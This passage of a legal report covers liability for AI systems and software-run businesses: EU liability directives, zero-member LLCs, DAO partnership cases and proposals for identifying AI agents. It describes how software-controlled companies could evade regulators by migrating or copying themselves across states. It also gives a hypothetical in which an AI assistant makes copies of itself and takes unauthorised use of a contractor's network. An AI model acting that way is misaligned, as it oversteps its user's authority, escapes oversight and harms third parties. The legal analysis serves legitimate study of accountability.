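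Parliament attached a draft regulation under which operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They could not escape liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they could prove that they were not at fault. They would also have to pay for harm caused by a hacker's interference if the hacker was untraceable or had no money.

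This draft partly shielded operators by capping their strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other economic losses. Everyone harmed in the same operation would share the cap. If a high-risk system injured eight people and each lost €500,000, the operator would owe each of them €250,000. They might recover more from the manufacturer under product liability law. In 2017 Parliament had said that a future law should not restrict compensation for personal injury merely because a robot had caused it. By 2020 Parliament had rejected electronic persons, but its draft still restricted this compensation. Parliament also opposed using public money for an EU-wide compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance.

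### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission did not adopt Parliament's plan for strict liability and compulsory insurance. In September 2022 it proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and would have presumed causation under certain conditions.

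The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US vice president JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American opposition might have influenced the decision, but the proposal was already in trouble. Poland, which held the EU Council presidency in early 2025, had wanted to keep working on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The formal withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records.

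A year later, members of Parliament were split over whether to revive the rules, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps the withdrawal had left. Recent incidents with AI agents had made questions of liability more pressing, including who should be responsible for harm during testing.

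### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU did reform its law on defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, and as of early December 2026 its starting date still stands. Under a correction of 7 May 2026, it covers products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. Member states must have their own laws in place by 9 December. Earlier products stay under the old rules, so if a firm sold the delivery robot on 8 December, those rules would cover an accident in 2028.

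The new directive expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Manufacturers include any firm that develops a product or puts its own name on one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells another developer's AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for injuries caused by a defect. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can sue the firm that handled storage and dispatch. If she cannot identify any of these in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, and the distributor becomes liable if it does not do so within a month.

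For the injured pedestrian, this solves much of the problem of the four firms. The firm that built the robot is liable for defective navigation software as well as for its own work, if it installed the software or agreed to its installation. If the software firm is liable too, she can claim the full amount from either. She still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the directive makes both easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

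The directive also prevents contracts and national laws from limiting this liability toward the victim. A member state could still create electronic persons, but it could not use them to free a manufacturer from liability under the directive.

### Losses that remain uncompensated

The directive compensates only people, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A clinic or hospital would have no claim if an AI agent wiped its records or disabled its appointment system. Nor would a person whose agent lost their money. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. These victims would have to claim under contract law or national liability rules, without the help with evidence that the AI Liability Directive would have given them.

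Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The expert group had advised against allowing this defence for new digital technologies. The defence could defeat a claim in the kind of case that worried Parliament in 2017, in which a system learns to do something nobody expected. If the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates, the defence also depends on what was discoverable while it had that control. Member states can remove the defence for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

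The directive may also fail to cover harm during testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an unreleased agent escaped from a test and damaged someone's home computer, the developer could argue that it had done neither. The victim might reply that a commercial test counts as putting the agent into service, which the directive defines as its first use "in the course of a commercial activity". It is not clear who would win.

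A firm that deploys a robot or an AI agent is not normally liable under the directive unless it also made, imported, sold or substantially modified the system. Some countries have strict liability rules that would cover the delivery firm, but the expert group found that these vary widely. Elsewhere the pedestrian would have to prove that the firm was careless.

Finally, the liable firms may have no money. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. It allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist. The compulsory insurance and compensation fund on Parliament's 2017 list would have helped, and neither required the robot to be a legal person. Without them, if the robot's manufacturer is bankrupt and no other firm is liable for the defect, the pedestrian could bear the whole €600,000.

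## Companies run by software with no human owner

The European Union considered making robots legal persons and decided against it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that some American states had already made something similar possible, perhaps unintentionally, through the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible business form whose owners are called members. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) argued that an LLC could continue after its last member left, with software making all its decisions. Such a company would have no owner for an injured person to hold responsible.

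### Bayern's four steps

Bayern began with Bitcoin, which lets anyone who holds a digital key send money without a bank. Software can hold a key too, so a program that runs vending machines could take customers' payments and pay people to restock the machines. But it could not own the machines or sue a supplier, because the law treats software as property. It would need to act through a legal person, and an LLC suits this because a private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its rules.

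Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) sets out the procedure:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

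The legal person is the company, not the software, but only the software is left to exercise the company's rights. The software need not be intelligent. A simple program that brokers online storage could run such a company, provided it had some way to hire a lawyer when someone sued.

The second step, in which the members agree to decisions they cannot foresee, is less doubtful than it may look. Businesses already pay their owners according to formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that courts enforce the result if the operating agreement makes it binding. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step.

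### Whether a company can have no members

More than twenty states have based their LLC laws on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under section 701(a)(3), a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Section 110(c) of the 2006 version lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. Bayern concludes that a founder could replace 90 days with 90 years or delete the limit.

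Section 701(a)(4) of New York's statute allows a company to go without members for "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Virginia lets a company start without members and sets no default time limit.

These provisions have ordinary uses. They let a company continue when a parent who was its only member dies a few weeks before the children take over, and they let lawyers register "shelf" companies in advance for clients who need one quickly.

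The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied to Bayern in a series of blog posts and then in an article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018). According to Bayern's summary, the reply relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. The statutes also assume that members or managers run the company, and New York's refers to a manager as "him or her". Scherer concluded that legislators had meant humans to stay in control and that courts would reject the opposite result as absurd.

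Bayern answered that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute expressly covers companies with no members. The model Act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so the label does not prove that the company has members. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, despite the phrase "him or her".

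Bayern's argument about definitions is stronger than Scherer's. But a rule that lets a company go without members until a new one joins is weak evidence that legislators meant to let it go without members forever, so Scherer's point about intent has some force. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) also called Bayern's reading of the New York and model statutes questionable.

Bayern doubts that a court would ever face the question in the abstract. He imagines a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. They have no obvious legal claim, and it would be unfair to give the seller both the house and the money. The example favours Bayern's argument because everyone in it has received what they were owed. A judge facing an injured, unpaid claimant would have more reason to look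 for a way around the founder's withdrawal.

Even if Scherer is right, the company does not cease to exist on the ninety-first day. Dissolution starts a winding-up period that can last for years, and the company can still own property, sue and be sued during that time. This limits the dispute's importance to an injured person, because the company has the same assets to pay claims after dissolution as before. If a court held that the founder had never validly left, the founder would still be a member with limited liability.

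### Two companies that own each other

Bayern also describes a version that doesn't leave a company without members. The founder forms companies A and B, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, and software controls both. Delaware law bars a corporation's subsidiary from voting shares in its parent, but LLC statutes usually have no such rule. LoPucki, who doubted the single-company version, accepted that this one could work under the same statutes.

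Another version keeps human members but takes away their power. Bayern imagines a company that pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members. Any decision to override the software needs 990 votes, and 20 of the members have agreed in advance to vote against everything. That leaves at most 980 votes, so the members cannot override the software.

The law is stricter outside the United States. LoPucki examined the most suitable business form in eight other places, and none allowed a company without members. The United Kingdom and Switzerland also prohibited companies from owning each other in a circle. Six of the eight required at least one human director, partner or representative. But software could pay someone to fill the post, since "nominee" directors already sell their services and follow instructions. Two such people were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies.

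### What anyone has tested

Bayern's 2019 article cites no court decision on an ownerless company run by software. It uses rulings on related matters, such as when a deadlocked company must dissolve, to predict what courts would do. The closest thing to a test took place at a companies registry.

LoPucki tested whether a Delaware corporation needs a human board. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires a board of directors "except as may be otherwise provided" in the law or in the company's certificate. He formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate providing that it would have no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware accepted the certificate and, later, an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing.

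The registry did not object to the experiment, but a judge might. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the more usual view that corporations must have human managers, while other firms may have legal persons as managers. It recommends keeping this distinction and allowing AI managers only in private and noncorporate firms. BA 230 Corporation also had a law professor behind it, so the experiment did not test what happens when the founder leaves.

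More recently, a clinic at Brooklyn Law School considered how an AI system might take part in a Wyoming company, either as the managing member or by holding a membership interest of its own (Brooklyn Law School, *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI*, 2025). This is probably harder to fit within existing law than Bayern's method. Statutes of this type define a member as a person, so an AI system would have to be a legal person before it could join, whereas Bayern's software never becomes a member.

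Someone who wants an AI agent to run a business does not need any of these structures. They can remain the sole member and leave the decisions to the agent. They are then the legal owner, however little work they do, and a claimant has somebody to investigate. Bayern thinks this differs only slightly from having no human owner, because a sole member can promise by contract not to interfere.

Some states have changed their laws to give software a larger role in companies, though not in response to companies without owners. Vermont lets an LLC govern itself "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, which keeps a shared record across many computers. A Wyoming bill on decentralised organisations distinguished "algorithmically managed" companies from those managed by members, but *WYOMING’S LEGAL DAO-SASTER* criticised the bill for not defining "algorithmically managed". Other states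 have passed laws denying AI legal personality.

### Why LoPucki expected criminals to benefit

Bayern saw few general disadvantages in letting software control a company, since software can already do most of the same things with the help of one willing human. LoPucki thought removing the human was the main danger. The threat of prison or disgrace may deter a human who controls a company, but not software. Unless someone has programmed it to take account of the people it harms, software may also do things that even an unscrupulous owner would not.

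He expected such companies to prosper most in crime, where these advantages are greatest. Software can already encrypt a hospital's files and collect a ransom in Bitcoin without a company. But it cannot easily use the money to lease an office or open a bank account, because legitimate businesses want to know whom they are dealing with. Using a false human identity is a crime, and the identity might be exposed at any time. A company would give the software a lawful identity, and businesses are used to dealing with different employees of the same company.

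LoPucki was making a prediction, since he had no actual case of a criminal company without a human controller. The prediction also depends on nobody being able to prosecute the founder. A founder who programmed the software to commit crimes is guilty too. But if the founder gave the software only a general goal, such as making as much money as possible, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended any particular crime, although LoPucki thought they might prove recklessness. He listed avoiding liability among the reasons people would set up these companies.

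Cost is less of an obstacle than it was in 2018. LoPucki estimated that software able to run a complex business might need a computer costing between $500,000 and $1 million. Anyone can now rent a capable AI agent for far less.

### Registration, secrecy and escape

A single state would find it hard to ban ownerless companies. A company can register in one state and do business in almost any other, and courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to its internal affairs. One permissive state would therefore be enough for Bayern's method to work across the country.

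States also earn money from registrations. LoPucki reports that company fees and taxes made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. A legislature that imposed strict checks would lose some of this income, and the companies it wanted to control could register elsewhere. Bayern thinks legislatures could easily amend their statutes if they disliked his method. LoPucki replies that competition for fees makes such amendments unlikely, and that they would be ineffective if only one state adopted them.

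Secrecy makes enforcement even harder. Every Delaware corporation needs a registered agent to receive legal papers, but the agent does not have to know who ultimately owns the corporation. Researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

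When LoPucki wrote, bills to make companies disclose their owners had been before Congress for nine years. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even a strict disclosure law would need a rule for what a company with no owner should report.

A company can also leave a state that becomes hostile. In the simplest method LoPucki describes, it forms a second company elsewhere, transfers its assets to that company and dissolves itself. The assets can stay where they are, because only their legal owner changes.

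Software running a company with no human owner could also survive by copying itself into companies in other states. LoPucki imagines ten states that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. If the software set up one company in each state, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65%. In 2018 a new company could cost as little as $70. Copying the software may also become easier. Blycha and colleagues cite research by Anthropic, published in October 2026, on AI models that may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre.

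A creditor might still be able to collect after a company moves. A state can seize property within its borders even if the company that owns it is registered elsewhere. If the old company gave its assets away to avoid paying a debt, the creditor could ask a court to undo the transfer. Collecting would be harder if the assets were digital and the creditor could not find out which company held them.

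### What a victim could collect

Suppose a founder forms an LLC to deliver parcels by drone, puts in $60,000 and then withdraws from the company. The operating agreement requires the software to send the founder any spare cash, and over two years it sends $150,000. A drone then hits a car and injures the driver, whose losses come to $700,000. The company has $90,000 left and no insurance.

The driver can sue the company like any other company. If the software fails to hire a lawyer, the driver may win by default. A judgment is easy to enforce against drones or a bank account. But if the company keeps its $90,000 in Bitcoin, the driver needs the digital keys to collect it. Bayern suggests that courts could order officials to enter the computer system and seize the keys, but someone would first have to find the computer.

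The registered agent does not owe the company's debts, but may help the driver find someone who does. Delaware requires a corporation to give its agent the name and contact details of a human who can receive messages. That person might be a nominee who knows nothing, or might lead the driver to the founder.

Piercing the veil is of little use when a company has no human owner. If companies A and B own each other, piercing A's veil leads to B, and piercing B's leads back to A. The driver might recover something if B had its own money, but would never reach a human this way. The driver could make a better case from the founder's $150,000, arguing that someone who receives all the profits is the owner in substance. The founder would reply that the software made every decision, which makes the usual control test hard to satisfy.

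The founder could also be liable for negligence, as Bayern acknowledged in 2014. A designer who launched an unreasonably dangerous system would probably be liable with or without a company. The driver would have to show, for instance, that the founder released the drones without testing how they behaved near roads.

LoPucki was more pessimistic about claims against founders, and pointed out that founders could limit their liability by giving up control at launch. The two views are compatible. A founder who was careless at launch remains liable for it. But if a well-tested system starts flying too low two years after launch, its founder can argue that they no longer had the power to correct it. The driver's best answer is probably that giving up that power could itself be negligent if the danger was foreseeable.

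LoPucki also describes a way to make the founder harder to find. A shell company could set up the business, give up any claim to it and dissolve. The human behind the shell would still be liable for carelessly choosing or launching the software, but the driver would have to find out who that was.

German law shows how a legislature can discourage founders from abandoning a company. Shareholders of a German limited liability company are liable to it for the resulting damage if they deliberately, or through gross negligence, leave its management to someone not allowed to be a director. A court might extend this rule to software, though the rule's wording refers to a person.

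The driver could also sue the software's developer, if that was someone other than the founder. The driver has more reason to do this when the company has no owner, but would still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

Finally, the driver could try to recover money the company paid out. The founder received $150,000 and may have given nothing in return. If those payments left the company with unreasonably little for a business that flies drones over traffic, a court could order the founder to return them. Payments to a repair firm or a computing provider would be much harder to recover if the price was fair.

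If all of the $150,000 were recovered, the driver would collect $240,000 and bear the other $460,000, unless the founder or the developer had been at fault. An ordinary company with one careful owner and the same money would leave the driver with about the same loss. But that owner could ground the drones after the first near miss, buy insurance or offer a settlement to protect the business, whereas an ownerless company would do these things only if its software did them.

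In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) would allow corporate structures for AI if necessary, but with the same limits on limited liability that apply to other companies. He also recommends requiring financial security for potential harm.

Bayern's own 2014 proposals partly conflict with this. To encourage developers to use LLCs, he suggested that future statutes might treat harm by an electronic agent as the company's wrong and not the developer's. That would bar the driver's negligence claim against whoever built the system, creating the liability shield that critics fear. In return, the company would pay an annual fee, provide a digital address for legal papers, and have to satisfy any judgment against it to continue operating.

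The last condition would work well against a profitable company that needed to stay in business. It would do little for the driver if the company had only $90,000, or if its software could start again under a new name for $70. Compulsory insurance would protect the driver better, as long as the state checked for it before registering the company and the insurer had to pay even after the company closed.

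## Members of decentralised online organisations in court

Bayern's founder registers a company before leaving software in charge of it, but many online groups have let software handle their money without registering anything. These groups call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO keeps its funds on a blockchain, in programs called smart contracts that carry out transactions automatically. People who hold the DAO's tokens can propose actions and vote on them, usually with one vote per token. If a proposal to pay a contractor gets enough votes, the smart contracts can release the money without a bank's involvement or a director's signature.

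Most DAOs are not AI entities, because people make the decisions, but they are good evidence of who pays when an organisation works through software and no statute protects the people behind it. The crypto community had debated for years whether a DAO shields its members from liability, according to JD Supra's *DAO or Dare*. American courts have since allowed claims against some members to go ahead. In the Tin Council case, the members owed nothing because Parliament had created a legal person without mentioning their liability. Members of an unregistered DAO may be liable for all its debts, because the default rule there is that members are liable unless a statute protects them.

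### The partnership rule

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Two friends who sell cakes at a market and split the takings are probably partners, even if they have never discussed forming a partnership. Courts look at whether people have a right to help manage the business, share its profits and losses, and contribute money, property or work. A right to take part in management is nearly essential, while profit sharing is only evidence of a partnership. People can avoid the rule by forming a company or another recognised entity.

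Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the whole debt from any of them. If ten equal partners owe $1 million and nine have disappeared, the tenth is liable for the full amount and has to try to recover $900,000 from the others. Partners have this liability even though a Californian partnership is itself a legal person.

### The theft from bZx

bZx was a service for lending cryptocurrency and trading it with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, at first controlled it through an ordinary limited liability company, bZeroX LLC. In August 2021 the company transferred its assets to a DAO run by holders of the BZRX token, and then dissolved. Kistner said on a public call that if regulators asked the project to comply, there would be nothing the founders could do, because "we've given it all to the community".

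That November, a bZx developer opened a Word document attached to an email. Malicious software in the document gave a hacker access to the developer's private key, which controlled users' funds on two of the three blockchains that bZx used. The hacker took about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan that included "debt tokens", which it would gradually buy back from the victims. The victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

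In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), nineteen bZx users sued for negligence after losing between $800 and $450,000 each, or $1.7 million in total. The defendants included the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) itself, its two founders, two of the founders' companies and two investment firms. Judge Larry Burns of the federal court for the Southern District of California had to decide whether the case could go ahead. At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim.

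Burns held that the users had plausibly alleged a partnership among the token holders, who could vote on how to spend the DAO's money and could distribute it to themselves. The founders objected that unlimited liability for every token holder would radically expand partnership law. Burns replied that they had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC or another entity with limited liability. The founders had given up a liability shield when they closed their LLC, apparently to put the service beyond regulators' reach.

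Burns treated anyone who held a BZRX token as a partner. On that view, a user who had lost $450,000 could claim the full amount from someone who held $50 of tokens. A victim who held tokens would also be a partner in the organisation they were suing. The defendants argued that this made the nineteen users unfit to represent the other victims, but the complaint did not clearly show that any of the nineteen had held BZRX.

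Burns dismissed the claims against the founders' two companies and Bean, at least temporarily. The users had not alleged that either company held tokens, and Bean's only alleged link to California was that he had discussed the business with Kistner there. The investment firms remained in the case but denied having held BZRX. One, Hashed, said that an unidentified South Korean citizen had made the investment. Burns left that question for later evidence. He did not find that anyone had been careless or order anyone to pay.

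The users also had to show that the DAO owed them a duty of care, because California does not usually allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Burns found a "special relationship" between the service and its users, partly because the service had allegedly promised them that they need not worry about hackers. A stranger who lost money through a DAO's carelessness might fail at this step, even if the DAO had many wealthy partners.

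### The regulator's case against Ooki

In December 2021 bZx encouraged its users to move to a successor run by the Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, fined bZeroX and its two founders $250,000 in a settlement. It also sued the Ooki DAO for operating an illegal trading platform.

Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that the DAO had no address to which the CFTC could send the lawsuit, so the CFTC used the DAO's online chat box and discussion forum, and the court accepted this. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the court reasoned that the CFTC had adequately alleged that the DAO was an unincorporated association. An unincorporated association is a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company, and claimants can sue it under its own name.

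Nobody defended Ooki DAO in the CFTC's case against it. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto firm Grayscale, gave a likely reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*: anyone who appeared in court for the DAO would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable.

The CFTC won *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* by default in June 2023, and the federal court for the Northern District of California ordered the DAO to pay $643,542. The court also permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, according to McGinley (2023), in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*. The order extended to firms that hosted the DAO's website or registered its domain name, so the regulator could act against the site without finding any members.

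According to Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations*, the ruling held that a DAO is an unincorporated association and is liable for breaking federal commodities law. The ruling is fairly weak authority because the DAO put forward no defence. It also gave the victims of the theft no compensation, since the $643,542 was a penalty owed to the government. The judgment was against the DAO, not its members.

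The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as the token holders who voted on its governance. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage good governance. Holders could avoid becoming members by not voting, even on proposals to make the service safer.

### Lido and its investors

Lido pools its customers' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and puts it up as collateral to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. This earns rewards, of which Lido keeps 5%, or about $50 million a year. One of its three founders lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, a remote Australian territory. The third's whereabouts were apparently unknown.

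Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued under a federal law that lets buyers recover their money if a security should have been registered but was not. Because the founders were out of reach, he also sued four investment firms as partners in Lido. Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens, while Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and Dragonfly $25 million. Robot Ventures was one of several buyers in a sale of 3% of the tokens.

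As in the Ooki case, notice of the lawsuit reached Lido through its online forum, in a post titled *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint*. A company called Dolphin then appeared in court, without claiming to represent Lido, and argued that Lido was just autonomous software that anyone could copy and that could not be sued.

Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected Dolphin's argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, and Chhabria called these "the actions of an entity run by people". An organisation with no employees, whose decisions came from an AI agent, could make this argument more strongly. A claimant would have to show that people still owned the business and had agreed to run it through the agent.

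Chhabria decided which investors might be partners by looking at what each had done:

- Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development and written code for it.
- Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, and had given its opinion on Lido's priorities on at least one occasion.
- Dragonfly was a closer case, but it had used its tokens to vote to sell itself more tokens, and had said it looked forward to being more active.
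- Robot Ventures had bought tokens and, as far as the complaint showed, done nothing else.

The judge let the claims against the first three go ahead but dismissed those against Robot Ventures. A partner did not need to control Lido alone, but had to share in managing it. Ordinary token holders were not automatically partners, because many had no meaningful say. For the same reason, he rejected the defendants' argument that Samuels shared the blame because buying tokens had made him a partner.

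This ruling differs from *Sarcuni* partly because the claimants chose to argue different things. The bZx users said all token holders were partners, whereas Samuels said only large, active holders were. Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a narrower partnership, perhaps of the founders alone, or a broader one of all token holders. He also noted that partners might not be liable for anything Lido did before they joined.

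In his ruling, Chhabria relied on large investments combined with promises to take part in governance or evidence of having done so, and he dismissed the claims against a firm that had only bought tokens. Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, therefore seems to have exaggerated when he said, as DL News reported, that even posting in a forum could make someone liable under the ruling. But Chhabria did not say how little participation would be enough, so a small holder who votes regularly has some reason to worry.

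Later decisions have mostly concerned procedure. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court found the Lido defendants had waited too long to ask for private arbitration. In October, the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (2025), a suit over the Compound DAO's tokens. An investor had litigated for twenty months before invoking an arbitration clause in an agreement it had never signed, between the buyers and their exchange. The decision is not precedent, and it did not address whether the investors were partners.

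These cases show that a partnership claim can survive an early challenge, but they don't show that token holders have had to pay one. The threat of liability still matters because wealthy investors may settle to avoid a trial. In November 2026, *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO* (Hoppe, 2026) still advised DAOs to adopt a recognised legal form to limit personal liability.

### Wyoming's two laws

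Some states now offer DAOs a liability shield. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* names Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming. Wyoming has passed two laws, one for DAOs that want to operate as companies and one for those with a nonprofit purpose.

Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as a kind of LLC, which gives its members the usual limited liability. In return, the DAO must disclose its status in its name and founding document, keep a registered agent in the state, and publish an identifier for the smart contracts that help run it. The founding document must also warn members that they may have fewer rights than in an ordinary LLC, because the DAO can reduce or remove the duties that members owe one another.

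As passed in 2021, the law let founders choose between management by members and management by algorithm. If they chose an algorithm, the smart contracts had to be updatable so that someone could correct mistakes. In 2022 the legislature amended the law, and management now belongs either to the members or to the members together with the smart contracts. The change makes the law less useful for creating a company with no human owner.

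The 2024 law created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which must have at least 100 members and a shared nonprofit purpose. It is a legal person, and its members have limited liability. It can run a profitable business, but it must spend the profits on its purpose and cannot pay dividends. It can pay members reasonable compensation for their work, including voting. It does not have to register with the state, but it may file the name of an agent to receive legal papers.

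The ban on dividends would be a drawback for some DAOs. The bZx token holders would have had to give up their power to distribute the treasury among themselves, and Lido could never pay its fees out to investors as profit. A DAO that wants to make money for its members can still have limited liability under the 2021 law, which has no such ban.

Registration in Wyoming would probably protect members in California too, because California's partnership rule does not apply to associations formed under a different kind of statute, including one from another state. Neither Wyoming law requires a DAO to carry liability insurance or hold a minimum amount of money.

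### What registration would have changed for the bZx victims

If the bZx DAO had registered as a Wyoming LLC before the theft, the users could still have sued it for negligence, but they would have lost their claim against the token holders as partners. If, for example, the DAO had $5 million left and owed its users the full $55 million, it could pay each user about nine cents for each dollar lost, and the nineteen users would collect about $155,000 of their $1.7 million. Without registration, they could try to collect the other $1,545,000 from any partner they could find, such as an investment firm.

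The users could still sue individuals for their own carelessness, whether or not the DAO was registered. They might sue the developer who opened the document, or whoever left two of the three blockchains less secure than the third. But a developer probably could not pay $1.5 million. A court could also pierce the registered DAO's veil, for instance if its members had emptied the treasury after the theft.

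Registration would have helped the victims in some ways. They could have delivered the lawsuit to a registered agent. Members could have hired lawyers for the DAO without risking their own savings, so the DAO would have been more likely to appear in court and negotiate. And if every partner was anonymous or poor, the victims would have lost little by giving up their claim against the partners.

### Defendants nobody can identify

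Unlimited liability helps a victim only if they can find someone who is liable. A blockchain publicly records which digital wallet cast a vote, but not who owns the wallet. Samuels could name Lido's investors because they and Lido had publicised their involvement. If the investors had bought their tokens anonymously, he would have been left with two founders overseas and a third he could not find.

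The victims in *Risley v. Universal Navigation* had lost money on "scam tokens" bought through a decentralised exchange. Chhabria recounts that they could not identify the people who had issued the tokens, so they sued the exchange's developers and investors. They lost, and Donoho reports that a federal appeal court ruled against their securities claim in February 2025. The appeal court distinguished an exchange that trades with its customers from one whose operators only write the code. The courts did not decide the case on partnership law, but the victims were left without a defendant who had to pay.

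AI agents could make both problems worse. Token holders who let an agent make all the decisions would look more like Robot Ventures than Paradigm, so a court might not treat them as partners. A claimant could reply that choosing the agent and keeping the power to replace it count as managing the business. If no humans owned the business, the partnership rule would not apply, because it requires at least two persons and an AI system is not a person.

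An AI agent can also hold the keys to a wallet and vote with the tokens in it. A claimant who traced the wallet might then find only software, unless a register like the one Blycha and colleagues propose showed who was responsible for the agent.

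## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 for AI agents' legal status

A register that links every AI agent to a responsible person works only if someone can tell one agent from another. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think courts will have to make this distinction before they can hold anyone liable. They propose a new kind of legal person, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run.

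### Which AI did it

Their main example is set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant, a version of Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. One log contains the name of the AI agent that approved the change, but nobody admits to running it, and the small open-source agents no longer exist.

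Investigators could count the seventeen copies as one agent or as seventeen. Counting by model doesn't help much, because agents built on different companies' models can work toward one goal, while two copies of the same model may compete if one has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. An agent can also change gradually as its owner updates its model, instructions and memory. Counting by behaviour is also unreliable, since two copies can act alike and still have different goals.

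Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. One of these, "thin identity", links an AI's act to a principal, the person on whose behalf it acted. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Principals have a reason to hide the link, and starting a new copy of a model is far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company.

"Thick identity" picks out a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that the law can direct penalties and rewards at the AI itself. The argument for it compares AI agents to human employees. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the employer may have had no way of knowing the worker's plans, but the worker could have decided not to attack. A law that punished only employers would therefore leave unpunished the person best able to prevent the harm. The owner of an AI agent is in a similar position to the employer,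 because watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

Penalties work only if they reach the right unit. For example, a court might always blame Anna for what she or her twin, Betty, does. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets her way, Anna can take the blame and give her money to Betty before the court seizes it. The second case closely resembles a liability shield, because a group of agents with shared goals could leave the debts with one legal person and the money with another.

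### How an A-corp would work

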